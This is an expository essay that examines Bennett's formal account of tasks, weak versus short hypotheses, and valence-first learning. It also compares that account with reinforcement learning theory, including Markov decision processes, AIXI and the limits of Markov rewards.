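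The definition of a task has changed little since it became a pair. Bennett (2026) uses the same definition in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, but calls weakness (the number of statements compatible with a hypothesis) "freedom" because people disliked the old name.

### Is correctness assumed?

One objection is that the definition assumes what it most needs to explain. We decided that the bacterium should run when sugar is rising, then wrote that decision in symbols. Bennett acknowledges this in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, where he says that goal-directed behaviour means only that some outputs are correct and others are not, and adds, "It is arbitrary." He leaves feeling and reward outside the paper's scope.

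A general definition of tasks can leave *D* arbitrary, just as a definition of a contract doesn't have to say which contracts are fair. But embodied and enactive theorists claim that an organism's task comes from its own make-up, and an arbitrary *D* isn't enough to support that claim.

Bennett (2023) answers that preferences come from feelings, and feelings come from natural selection. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica make the connection more direct by suggesting that we think of "correct" as "fit". The inputs of an organism's task are then all the statements its body can express in which it can still remain fit, and the correct outputs are those in which it does remain fit. They add in a footnote that "correct" need not always mean "fit".

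This gives *D* some content but does not settle the disagreements about standards. The brooding octopus is fit if fitness means leaving offspring, but not if it means staying alive. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica also treat the history of an organism that is still alive as a set of examples of fit behaviour. This is too lenient, because if a mouse ignored food yesterday and survived, its mistake would count as fit behaviour.

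A related problem is that the definition makes correctness all or nothing. Bennett suggests in his thesis describing a living system by a task whose correct outputs are all those in which it stays alive. Hungry and well-fed mice would then be equally successful. He replies in *Computational Dualism* that different degrees of success correspond to different tasks. We could define one task as keeping blood sugar above 3 millimoles per litre and a stricter one as keeping it above 4. This works formally, but it doesn't explain why the stricter task matters to the mouse.

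Bennett gives his most ambitious answer in the thesis. He accepts David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, so he proposes starting with an "ought". As the world changes, only some things persist, and Bennett treats this as a kind of value judgement, which he calls the "cosmic ought". He argues that, over time, the world favours whatever preserves itself, and that the more specific purposes of living things develop from there.

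This explains reasonably well why the world contains so many things that are good at lasting, but much less convincingly why anything ought to last. A slab of granite may outlast every mouse now alive without being more successful than a mouse at anything the mouse is trying to do. Bennett recognises that existing isn't enough, because an organism can behave badly and go on existing for a while. He explains what is wrong with such behaviour by saying that the organism is in no condition to maintain its "homeostatic and reproductive goals", but those goals are what the cosmic ought was supposed to explain.

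There is also some tension with *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, where Bennett describes the environment as impartial about everything except whether things exist, and represents this by treating all tasks as equally probable. An impartial environment gives no reason to prefer the bacterium's task to the reversed one. Any reason would have to come from the cell's metabolism or ancestry, as in theories of adaptivity and evolved function. The formula helps us work out what follows from a given standard, but Bennett hasn't derived the standard from it.

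### Can anything have a task?

Another objection is that the definition is too permissive. In the thesis, Bennett applies it to a living organism and to a game of chess played as white, where the inputs are sequences of moves after which white can still win and the correct outputs are sequences in which white has won. He also gives a rock a vocabulary that includes facts such as "it is falling". A rock can therefore have a task, and that task can have a model. If the correct decision is to fall when someone lets go of the rock, the model is "falling".

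Bennett intends the framework to apply this widely. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* he claims that its starting assumptions hold in every conceivable environment. If they do, they can't by themselves distinguish bacteria from stones.

A defender can point out that, if we count only tasks that have a model, the definition limits which standards of correctness an observer can choose once the vocabulary is fixed. The original bacterium has six decisions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which of them are correct, but only nine give a task with a model. After we add *k*, only 14 of the 1,024 possible choices do. For a given set of situations, each statement can be a model for only one choice of correct decisions, so the number of choices with a model can never exceed the number of statements.

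The observer can still choose the vocabulary. Bennett says that any set of declarative programs can define an abstraction layer. An observer who wants the bacterium to have some other task may be able to give that task a model just by adding a suitable fact to the bacterium's vocabulary, as with *k*.

The best reply is that a vocabulary is supposed to describe a real body. Bennett and colleagues define it as the finite set of programs that a body can stably implement. Biologists could then test whether a bacterium has anything like *k* by looking for an internal condition that changes with the cell's success in finding food and affects its movement. If they found none, they would have to remove *k*, and the task would lose its model.

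That reply limits which tasks we can attribute to a bacterium, but it doesn't exclude the stone, because falling is a real condition of a stone. The rest of the organism definition doesn't exclude it either. Formally, preferences are just numbers attached to tasks, and feelings are just statements in the body's vocabulary. It would be silly for an observer to give the stone's task the number 1 and call its falling a feeling, but the definition allows it.

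Bennett does distinguish living things from stones in words. His thesis says that a self-preserving system acts on its surroundings to keep itself in existence, whereas other systems do nothing to preserve themselves. Chandaria and colleagues accordingly place his work with Welsh and Ciaunica among theories that tie consciousness to an organism's self-maintenance. But his definition of a task doesn't include self-maintenance. Adding Di Paolo's adaptivity requirement, that the organism register and counter its drift towards death, would exclude the stone and probably keep the bacterium. Adaptivity, rather than Bennett's formula, would then explain why the task belongs to the bacterium.

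## How an organism learns what completes its task

A young mouse meets a few of the situations in its task, does something in each, and is better or worse off afterwards. It never sees the full set of correct decisions, so it has to work out from those few cases what to do in situations it hasn't met yet.

In 2021 Bennett and Maruyama sketched how an agent could learn what completes its task. Their agent starts with compulsions, in the form of objective functions that score each pair of a situation and a response. It tries things out and collects the pairs that score well. This collection is an ostensive definition, or definition by example, as when a parent points at dogs to teach a child the word "dog". The agent then looks for a rule that is true of the good pairs and false of the other responses it could have made in the same situations. It can use this rule to choose a response in a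 new situation.

Suppose the mouse finds red and green berries. The red ones smell sweet and relieve its hunger, while the green ones have no smell and make it sick. The rule "eat berries that smell sweet" fits these examples and also covers a sweet-smelling black berry that the mouse finds later. An agent that had only stored its examples would have no entry for black berries. Bennett and Maruyama say that such an agent can mimic correct responses but doesn't know why they are correct. They accept that some sets of examples have no useful rule. If the good responses were random, the only accurate rule would be a list of them joined by "or".

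Turning scores into examples of correct responses is difficult. In Bennett and Maruyama's scheme, the correct responses are the ones that maximise the objective function, but a mouse that has eaten only grass seed can't know that hazelnuts would score higher. Its early examples are only the best responses it has found so far. Scores can also arrive late. If a green berry takes an hour to make the mouse sick, and in that hour the mouse has groomed itself, drunk from a puddle and run along a wall, it can't be sure the berry was the cause.

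Even with good examples, more than one rule may fit. "Eat berries that smell sweet" and "eat berries that smell sweet and are red" both fit everything the mouse has eaten so far, but only the first rule covers the sweet-smelling black berry.

### Weak rules

Bennett and Maruyama's agent chooses the weakest rule that fits its examples, meaning the one that rules out least. "Smells sweet" is weaker than "smells sweet and is red" because it leaves the colour open. In 2021 Bennett and Maruyama supported the preference for weak rules by appealing to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need to, but they offered no proof. Bennett later defined the weakness of a hypothesis *h* exactly, as the number of statements in its extension, |*Z*(*h*)|.

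Bennett gave one in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). Suppose an organism has learned a task with correct decisions *D* and has several models of it. In the situations it has met, every model allows exactly the decisions in *D*, so the models differ only in what they allow elsewhere. Let *n* be the number of statements that aren't decisions in any situation the organism has met, and *m* the number of those that a model *h* allows. Then *m* = |*Z*(*h*)| − |*D*|, so a weaker model has a larger *m*.

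Bennett then supposes that the organism's full task adds some of those *n* statements to the correct decisions. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones, and in 2ᵐ of them *h* allows every chosen statement. If every choice is equally likely, *h* generalises with probability 2ᵐ/2ⁿ, so the weakest model is the most likely to generalise.

### A bacterium that has met only rising sugar

For example, the toy bacterium's vocabulary is {*g*, *f*, *r*, *t*, *k*}, which stand for rising sugar, falling sugar, running, turning and meeting its need for food. It has encountered only rising sugar so far, so its only situation is {*g*} and its correct decisions are {*g*, *k*} and {*g*, *r*, *k*}.

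Two models fit this experience, {*k*} ("meet the need") and {*g*, *k*} ("meet the need while sugar is rising"). The extension of {*k*} has seven members, and that of {*g*, *k*} has two. When sugar falls for the first time, a cell using {*k*} can still select {*f*, *k*} or {*f*, *t*, *k*}, both of which are correct. A cell using {*g*, *k*} has nothing to select, because sugar can't rise and fall at once.

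By Bennett's count, five of the cell's 16 statements are decisions in rising sugar, which leaves *n* = 11. The rule {*k*} allows five of those 11, so its probability of generalising is 2⁵/2¹¹, or 1 in 64. The rule {*g*, *k*} allows none, so its probability is 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. The weaker rule, {*k*}, is therefore 32 times as likely to generalise.

This advantage depends heavily on how we count. In Bennett's count, a rule succeeds if it allows every correct decision, even if it also allows incorrect ones, which favours rules that allow more decisions. Suppose instead that a rule must also exclude every incorrect decision, so that it is a model of the full task. In falling sugar the cell has five possible decisions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose which of them are correct. {*k*} is a model under only one of these choices, and {*g*, *k*} is a model only under the choice in which no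 decision is correct. If all 32 choices are equally likely, the two rules tie. Requiring every situation to have a correct decision would break this tie, but two rules that each allowed at least one decision in falling sugar would still tie.

The tie is an example of the "no free lunch" result in learning theory, which says that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no method of generalising beats another on average. Weak rules can therefore do better only if the patterns they fit are more likely than others. Bennett and colleagues suggest why this might be so when they say that natural selection has shaped the body's language, so that a weak rule in it is likely to be a fit one. In the toy example, {*k*} works well because the cell's vocabulary contains a fact that tracks its need, and a cell would probably have such a fact only if its ancestors had benefited from it. This argument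 for weakness is more modest than the proof but more convincing.

The toy cell also has an easier job than a real learner. It can select "meet the need" directly, and it then turns when sugar is falling because nothing else meets the need. A real animal has to find out which movement brings relief. Bennett and colleagues don't think a single cell learns this way. In their view, the learning happened through natural selection over many generations, whereas animals such as nematode worms learn for themselves.

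### Weak rules and short rules

{*k*} is both shorter and weaker than {*g*, *k*}, so the bacterium gives us no reason to prefer weakness to simplicity. In many theories of learning, the best rule is the shortest one that fits the data, on the grounds that a learner that can compress its observations has probably found a real pattern in them. Whenever one rule consists of another plus some extra facts, the shorter rule is at least as weak, so the two criteria agree. They can disagree when neither rule contains the other, because a single fact may be very specific, such as "this is the berry from the third bush", while two broad facts together may allow many more possibilities.

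Bennett's 2023 paper compares the two recommendations on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, with four bits for a pair of two-bit numbers and four for their sum or product. There are 16 such pairs, so each operation has 16 correct strings. In each trial, the program received a random selection of the correct strings for one operation and found the weakest and the shortest rules that fitted them. The rules were logical expressions about the eight bits. A rule generalised if it gave the right output for all 16 pairs.

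| Operation | Examples seen, of 16 | Weakest rule generalised | Shortest rule generalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

The weakest rule did better than the shortest in every row, by a factor of 1.1 to 5. The middle of that range, two to three times, is a better guide than either extreme, because the smallest ratio is well within the margin of error and the largest compares two rates so low that a few more successes for the shortest rule would have changed it a lot. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest rules gave on average 98% of the correct outputs and the shortest gave 91%, so the shortest rules often failed by only a little.

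These results are in one way better evidence than the proof, because addition and multiplication are orderly tasks, not ones drawn at random from all possible tasks. But they are only two tasks, with 16 cases each, so a learner that has seen 14 cases has only two left to get right. Neither task involves anything like a body with needs. A larger test would need a method other than brute force to find the weakest rule, because the number of candidate rules grows very quickly.

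*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, which Bennett and colleagues summarise. In simulations with randomly generated vocabularies, choosing the weakest rule had no regret, meaning no other choice would have done better. Choosing the shortest rule had a regret of about 13.4 bits in one benchmark, which corresponds to odds worse by a factor of roughly 10,800. The simulations assumed a prior that represents ignorance about the task. Since the proof already shows that weakness is the best choice when every task is equally likely, the simulations seem to check the mathematics more than they test whether the assumption holds for real organisms.

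Bennett and colleagues also argue that a rule's length depends on how we write it down, while its weakness doesn't change once the body's language is fixed. That is true, but weakness still depends on which language is chosen. In the bacterium's vocabulary, {*g*} and {*r*} each have an extension of five statements. If we add a fact to the vocabulary that is true only when the cell turns in rising sugar, the extension of {*g*} grows to seven and that of {*r*} stays at five, although nothing in the water has changed. A real body might determine the vocabulary, but the arithmetic experiments had no body, so the programmer chose it.

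### Starting from valence

The learners described so far start with facts such as "sugar is rising" and build rules from them. Models of how people and machines learn about causes usually start with a list of variables too, and look for relations among them. In the March 2026 revision of *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett and colleagues propose that the learner instead starts with attraction and repulsion, then forms objects and properties by classifying what causes that attraction and repulsion.

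On this view, some states attract the mouse and others repel it, and "sweet berry" is a pattern that helps it anticipate which will come next. The mouse doesn't first perceive berries and then attach a value to each kind. Bennett and colleagues extend this to properties that seem to have no value, such as the colour red. They think red consists of a complex mixture of attractive and repulsive signals in different parts of the body. Hunger and thirst might be equally strong overall and still differ, because their mixtures differ.

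Bennett and colleagues use a story about rain to explain how a learner could work out causes from this. Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains, and has seen rain only when she wears one. He wants rain, so he forces her into the coat, but no rain comes. His mistake was to treat Alice wearing the coat on her own and Bob making her wear it as the same event. If his record of the forced case contains everything in the ordinary case plus the fact that he made it happen, that extra fact distinguishes the two cases. Bennett and colleagues call a statement made of such extra facts a causal identity. A learner can have one for itself, for another animal or for an object.

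A learner will form a causal identity only if its vocabulary is rich enough to express the difference that identity marks, and if that difference matters to its fitness. A fly, for example, needs to distinguish its own movement from the world's, because it can't navigate otherwise. Bennett and colleagues call the causal identity that marks an organism's own actions a first-order self.

Bennett (2025) argued informally in his thesis that learning has to begin with valence. The 2026 revision turns the argument into a theorem. Let μ be a statement that holds when the organism is viable, meaning that it can go on living. For any rule π, the set *Z*(π) ∩ *Z*(μ) contains the viable continuations that the rule leaves open. Bennett and colleagues measure what a rule costs as follows:

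*F*₂(π) = log₂|*Z*(μ)| − log₂|*Z*(π) ∩ *Z*(μ)|

The penalty is zero if the rule leaves every viable continuation open, and it rises by one bit each time the number left open halves. It is meant as a stand-in for free energy, a quantity that some neuroscientists think organisms minimise.

Suppose that every rule the learner can use must include some commitment, whatever the evidence, and that viability itself doesn't require this commitment. According to the theorem, the penalty increases whenever the commitment excludes a viable continuation that the rule would otherwise have left open. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the only safe thing to build in is the viability signal, which they identify with valence.

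We can check this on the bacterium by letting μ be {*k*}. The rule {*k*} leaves all seven viable statements open, so it loses no options. If the cell's construction forces every rule to include running, the best available rule is {*r*, *k*}, which leaves two open. The loss is log₂ 7 − log₂ 2, or about 1.8 bits, and one of the lost options is turning when sugar falls.

The proof is sound. Adding a commitment can only shrink a set, and a smaller set has a higher cost. The proof doesn't depend on μ being related to survival. If μ were "the cell is running", the same steps would show that the cell should build in nothing except running. Valence comes first in the theorem because the cost measures viability, and the reason for measuring viability has to come from natural selection or the organism's need to maintain itself.

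The cost also doesn't measure whether a rule is correct for the task. The empty rule, which allows the bacterium to do anything, scores zero, just as {*k*} does. A separate requirement, that a rule be correct, excludes the empty rule. The theorem concerns only what every rule must include. It allows for a body that comes with a sugar sensor, so *g* and *f* can be in the vocabulary from the start. Even an optimal learner in this sense has much built in besides valence.

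Real animals also seem to rely on assumptions that, by the theorem, would put them at a disadvantage in some environments. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while each lick set off a light and a click. Some rats then became ill, and others got an electric shock. The rats that became ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Rats are apparently predisposed to associate sickness with food. This would be a serious handicap in a world where noises were a sign of poison.

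In practice it saves time. The mouse that ate the green berry has an hour of events to sort through, and it may not survive many experiments. *F*₂ doesn't include the time or risk of learning, so a learner that is optimal by this measure might starve while keeping its options open. Bennett and colleagues allow elsewhere in the paper that hard-coding behaviour can be more efficient if the environment is very predictable. The rats' behaviour does support a weaker version of the valence-first idea, since the kind of harm determined which features of the same drink they learned to avoid.

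### Does the signal have to be felt?

In the theorem, valence is a distinction between viable and non-viable continuations. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) also defines valence by its function, as a positive or negative weighting that encourages approach or avoidance. Neither definition requires the signal to feel like anything.

Bennett and colleagues go further and claim that valence in living things is the basis of conscious experience. On their account, experience begins with the first-order self, a marker of the organism's own actions that accompanies everything it does. They hold that this marker is what it is like to be that organism, and they place houseflies at this stage.

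In Bennett and colleagues' own classification, feeling valence is a further step beyond learning from it. They place nematodes and box jellyfish at an earlier stage, in which animals store and order their experiences by valence and learn from them, yet there is nothing it is like to be one. Their step to felt qualities is also conditional. They say that if these qualities are complex patterns of valence, then a system with a first-order self and the right kind of processing has them. The theorem does not support the assumption that felt qualities are such patterns.

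A critic can therefore accept the whole formalism and say that an unfelt signal would serve the same function. The bacterium's *k* sorts decisions into correct and incorrect whether or not the cell feels hungry. A robot can subtract its own movement from what its camera registers, which is roughly what a first-order self does, and few people would conclude from this that the robot has experiences. Bennett and colleagues reply that a human without felt qualities would process information less efficiently, and so wouldn't be an exact functional copy of a conscious human. But the critic keeps all of the processing, including every attraction and repulsion, and denies only that these must be felt.

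Berg replies more directly in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (2026). To learn, a system needs to register whether it is getting closer to its goal or further away, so its error signal must have a sign. Berg argues that this sign can't be separated from its felt character because they are the same thing, which looks like optimisation from outside and is experience from inside. If that is right, an unfelt learning signal is impossible. The need for a sign is hard to dispute, but the critic denies that the sign and the feeling are identical. Taken at face value, Berg's claim would also mean that a short program that fits a straight line to data by reducing its errors has some experience, as do the nematodes that Bennett and colleagues leave out.

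In 2005 the psychologists Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice the expressions. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt. Valence seems to have affected their behavior without any feeling, which is the reverse of pain asymbolia, in which a feeling remains but no longer motivates. The evidence is not strong, because studies of unnoticed cues have a mixed record of replication and people may fail to report a slight feeling.

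## How this differs from an agent that maximises reward

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise a reward. This reward is very similar to a signal that is positive when an organism is doing well, is negative when it is doing badly, and changes what the organism does next. If a task in Bennett's sense were only a reward, the embodied account would add little to reinforcement learning theory, which engineers have used for decades.

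### Reward and the reward hypothesis

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines it as ⟨*S*, *A*, *R*, *T*, γ, *s*₀⟩. *S* is a set of states, *A* is a set of actions, and *s*₀ is the agent's starting state. *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *R* gives the reward, a single number. "Markov" means that the rewards and transitions depend only on the present step.

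A policy, π: *S* → *A*, assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and a mouse can have one unit of food now or two units after a delay. If the delay is six steps, the two units are worth 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06, so the mouse should wait. After seven steps they are worth about 0.96, so it should eat now. The value of a policy is the return the agent can expect from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

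In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a much broader claim, known as the reward hypothesis. He held that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be regarded as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (quoted in Bowling et al., *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). If he is right, the bacterium, the mouse and the hunger striker are all maximising reward, and we need only identify which reward each one maximises.

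### Comparing the parts

An MDP separates an agent from its environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for having a standard model of the environment but none of the agent. A learning algorithm is one example of what might happen inside an agent, not a general account of what an agent is. Bennett sees little point in separating agent and environment. His vocabulary covers brain, body and local surroundings together, and he describes thinking as a change in the state of the environment. Neither account tells us where a mouse ends and its environment begins, because reinforcement learning theorists leave the modeller to place the boundary and Bennett doesn't draw one.

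In an MDP, the states and actions exist before the agent acts, and the agent can observe which state it is in. Bennett's situations must be statements in the body's vocabulary, so "sugar is rising" can't be a situation for a cell without a sugar sensor. The contrast is weaker with a partially observable MDP, which theorists also use. There the agent receives only an observation, and a cell without a sugar sensor would get the same one whether sugar was rising or falling. In both accounts, the theorist first specifies the states of the world, and the organism has access to only some of the differences between them.

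*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) tested an agent that never receives the state of its environment. It chooses an interaction, such as stepping forward, and receives the interaction that actually took place, which might be a failed step. Hadfi put this agent and an ordinary reward-maximising agent, one at a time, in a maze with food. The ordinary agent got +5 for reaching food, 0.04 for an empty cell and −9 for an obstacle. The enactive agent valued a successful step at +10, a failed one at −1 and a turn at −0.3. With the shortest foresight, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the ordinary agent about 20, but the enactive agent's performance fell as it began to rely on longer sequences of movements.

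The two agents' scores are only loosely comparable, because foresight meant a number of interactions for one and a distance for the other. None of the enactive agent's values is defined in terms of food, so it ate only because it kept walking into food. Hadfi calls these values intrinsic, but he chose them, so the agent has no standard of its own even though the states are hidden from it. He describes programming such an agent as finding the values that produce the desired behaviour.

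The two accounts also measure success differently. A return is a sum, so an agent can make up for a loss now with a larger gain later. For Bennett, a decision is either correct or not, and it can be correct if it completes the task to an acceptable degree with an acceptable probability. This binary measure doesn't record how bad a failure is. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a grid has a goal in one square and a fire in another. An agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start both miss the goal, though walking into the fire is worse.

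Bennett's idea of learning is in one respect more conventional than his idea of an agent. *Three Dogmas* criticises researchers for treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and recommends treating it as continual adaptation. In Bennett's formalism, however, an organism that has found a model of its full task has nothing left to learn about that task, although it may go on to a larger one.

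Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in most applications a person chooses the reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must decide on a task for a learner, Bob, before she can look for a reward that will get him to do it. They therefore treat reward as a way to convey a task rather than define it. A bacterium differs from Bob because no designer chooses its task.

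### Computational dualism

Bennett's best-known objection to standard theories of intelligent agents is to judging software without considering what runs it, not to reward. He writes *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the hardware that interprets it and *f*₃ for the surroundings in which it succeeds or fails. The outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so nobody can work it out from *f*₁ alone.

Two small swimming robots that have to stay near sugar could run the same program, which outputs 1 when the sugar concentration is rising and 0 when it is falling. In the first robot, 1 makes the motor run straight ahead and 0 makes it turn, so the robot stays near the sugar. In the second, the wires are swapped, so the program takes the robot away from the sugar. The program can therefore be judged good or bad only for a particular wiring.

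Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are different substances that interact through the pineal gland. In his view, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a computer. Bennett (2025) adds in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a designer who decides whether an AI has fulfilled its purpose is also part of *f*₃. He proposes the order *f*₂(*f*₃(*f*₁)) instead, in which the interpreter *f*₂ is the laws of nature and the mind *f*₁ is part of the surroundings *f*₃ that those laws govern.

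### AIXI and the choice of machine

Bennett's main example is AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a starting probability, or prior. In the usual version, the prior for an environment ν is 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If that program is 10 bits long, the prior is 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, the prior is about one in a million. AIXI updates these probabilities as it observes the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. No real computer could run it exactly, but theorists have used it as an upper limit on intelligence.

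The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which for AIXI means the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for prediction, because switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, and a predictor that starts with a poor prior soon corrects it by learning from its mistakes.

An agent that acts may never make the mistakes it would learn from. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π, however poor, they define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after any other action. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program.

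In this example, value ranges from 0 to 1 and Leike and Hutter's parameter ε is 0.1. While AIXI follows π, it assigns a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or 10/11, to the punishing environment, so any other action is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If AIXI expects more than 0.1 from π, it sticks to π. Nothing it observes can then lower the probability of punishment, because the punishing environment looks just like the normal one until the agent departs from π.

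For example, suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then earn an average of 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of machine affects Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another, and with a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

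These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed way to identify the natural ones. We could require the chosen machine to simulate some reference machine with a short program, but we would then have to choose a natural reference machine. The requirement also wouldn't exclude much, since with ε at 0.1 the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to run the reference machine's programs.

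A better remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Exploration can be dangerous, because some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent that is guaranteed to succeed eventually has to take actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The guarantee still holds if the agent falls into a trap, as long as it then does as well as possible there.

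Leike and Hutter's result supports Bennett's conclusion better than it supports his analogy. The universal machine in AIXI determines the agent's starting beliefs, not the hardware it runs on. Changing the machine therefore produces a different policy, whereas rewiring the robot changed what the robot did but left its program alone. Bennett admits that he is using the notation loosely. The results about Legg–Hutter scores are closer to his point because we can change a policy's score without changing the policy, though we do so by changing the weighting of environments, not the agent's body.

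Bennett's own measure avoids the weighting and doesn't require a prior. In 2025 he called one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others too. But this leaves many systems unranked. For example, a cell that copes only with rising sugar is neither more nor less adaptable than one that copes only with falling sugar.

Bennett also compares vocabularies by how weak a model they allow. He defines utility as the number of statements compatible with the weakest model of a task, minus the number of correct decisions. For the toy bacterium in rising sugar, utility is 7 − 2 = 5 if the vocabulary includes *k*, the fact that the cell is meeting its need, and 3 − 1 = 2 if it doesn't. He acknowledges that some of the difference may only reflect having more statements to count. The vocabulary with the highest utility contains every possible fact, and no body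 could have it.

### Where reinforcement learning puts the body

Reinforcement learning theorists have a good reply to the charge of dualism. In their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Andrew Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of what it can control completely. A robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton, are therefore normally part of the environment. So is the source of the reward, even though an animal's rewards arise inside its body. Leike and Hutter's agent likewise receives each observation and reward from the environment.

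On this view, swapping the robot's wires changes the transition function *T*, which produces a different MDP with a different optimal policy. Calculating a policy's value in an MDP therefore already takes the body into account, so Bennett's argument has some force against universal scores for software but much less against MDPs.

But this reply makes the agent very small. If the muscles, the gut and the source of reward are all part of the environment, then the agent in a mouse is roughly whatever part of the brain selects its actions. Enactivists are talking about the whole mouse, which is the thing that starves.

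### Turning a task into a reward

For a single step, turning a task into a reward is easy. Pay the organism 1 for a correct decision and 0 for any other:

*R*(*s*, *d*) = 1 if *d* is in *D*, and 0 otherwise

The toy bacterium would earn 1 for running when sugar is rising or turning when it is falling. Maximising its reward would mean making only correct decisions, provided every situation has at least one. In the narrow tube, the cell can't turn when sugar is falling, so every decision available to it then would earn 0 and be optimal, although none is correct.

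Bennett and Maruyama's conversion in the other direction, from rewards to correctness, counts the decisions with the highest reward as correct. This discards some information, because decisions with rewards of −1 and −100 both become incorrect.

The same trick often works over many steps. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it contains all the policies, and only those, that choose from a fixed, non-empty list of permitted actions in each state. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to a permitted action and −1 to any other. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a similar reward, +1 or −1, when only one action is right in each state.

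Bennett's tasks fit this condition quite well, since *D* lists the correct decisions for each situation. If the situations don't overlap and each has a correct decision, some Markov reward will express the task. But that reward only copies *D*, so someone has to know which decisions are correct before writing the reward.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In some tasks, the right action in one state depends on the action taken in another. The smallest example in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' 2021 paper has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose an animal visits two feeding sites in turn and can eat or skip the meal at each. One meal is enough, two make it ill, and none leaves it hungry. Let *x*ₑ and *x*ₛ be the rewards for eating and skipping at the first site, and *y*ₑ and *y*ₛ the rewards at the second. Without discounting,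 the returns are as follows.

| First site | Second site | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | Skip | Yes | *x*ₑ + *y*ₛ |
| Skip | Eat | Yes | *x*ₛ + *y*ₑ |
| Eat | Eat | No | *x*ₑ + *y*ₑ |
| Skip | Skip | No | *x*ₛ + *y*ₛ |

The two acceptable returns add up to *x*ₑ + *x*ₛ + *y*ₑ + *y*ₛ, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only rescales the rewards at the second site. Whether eating at the second site is right depends on what the animal did at the first, and a Markov reward doesn't take that into account. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" if the state records only the agent's position.

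One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. If the state at the second site includes whether the animal has eaten, the reward can be 1 for eating when hungry or skipping when fed, and 0 otherwise, so that only the two acceptable courses are rewarded. A more general remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions at each step, there are more than a million possible sequences of actions after 20 steps, and an agent can't learn about each of them separately.

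Richer rewards still can't express every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* mentions the task of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, and neither does a reward for whole histories. If the random player gets the highest expected return, each sequence of moves it might play must have the same expected return, so an agent that always played one of those sequences would do just as well.

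These results don't favour Bennett's account, because his tasks have the same limitation. His decisions are statements about a single state, so they can't include what happened at the previous feeding site unless he adds a fact such as "has eaten" to the vocabulary, just as a reinforcement learning theorist has to add it to the state. He also can't require randomness by listing correct decisions, since each listed move would be correct every time.

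A cut-off on the return can express some tasks that exact optimality can't. Suppose two meals do the animal no harm, so it only has to eat at least once. No Markov reward makes all three acceptable policies equally good and skipping both meals worse. But if each meal gives a reward of 1, the returns are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and we can accept any policy with a return of at least 1. Abel, Dabney and colleagues allow for this by letting acceptable policies be near-optimal rather than optimal. This approach is close to Bennett's idea of completing a task to an acceptable degree.

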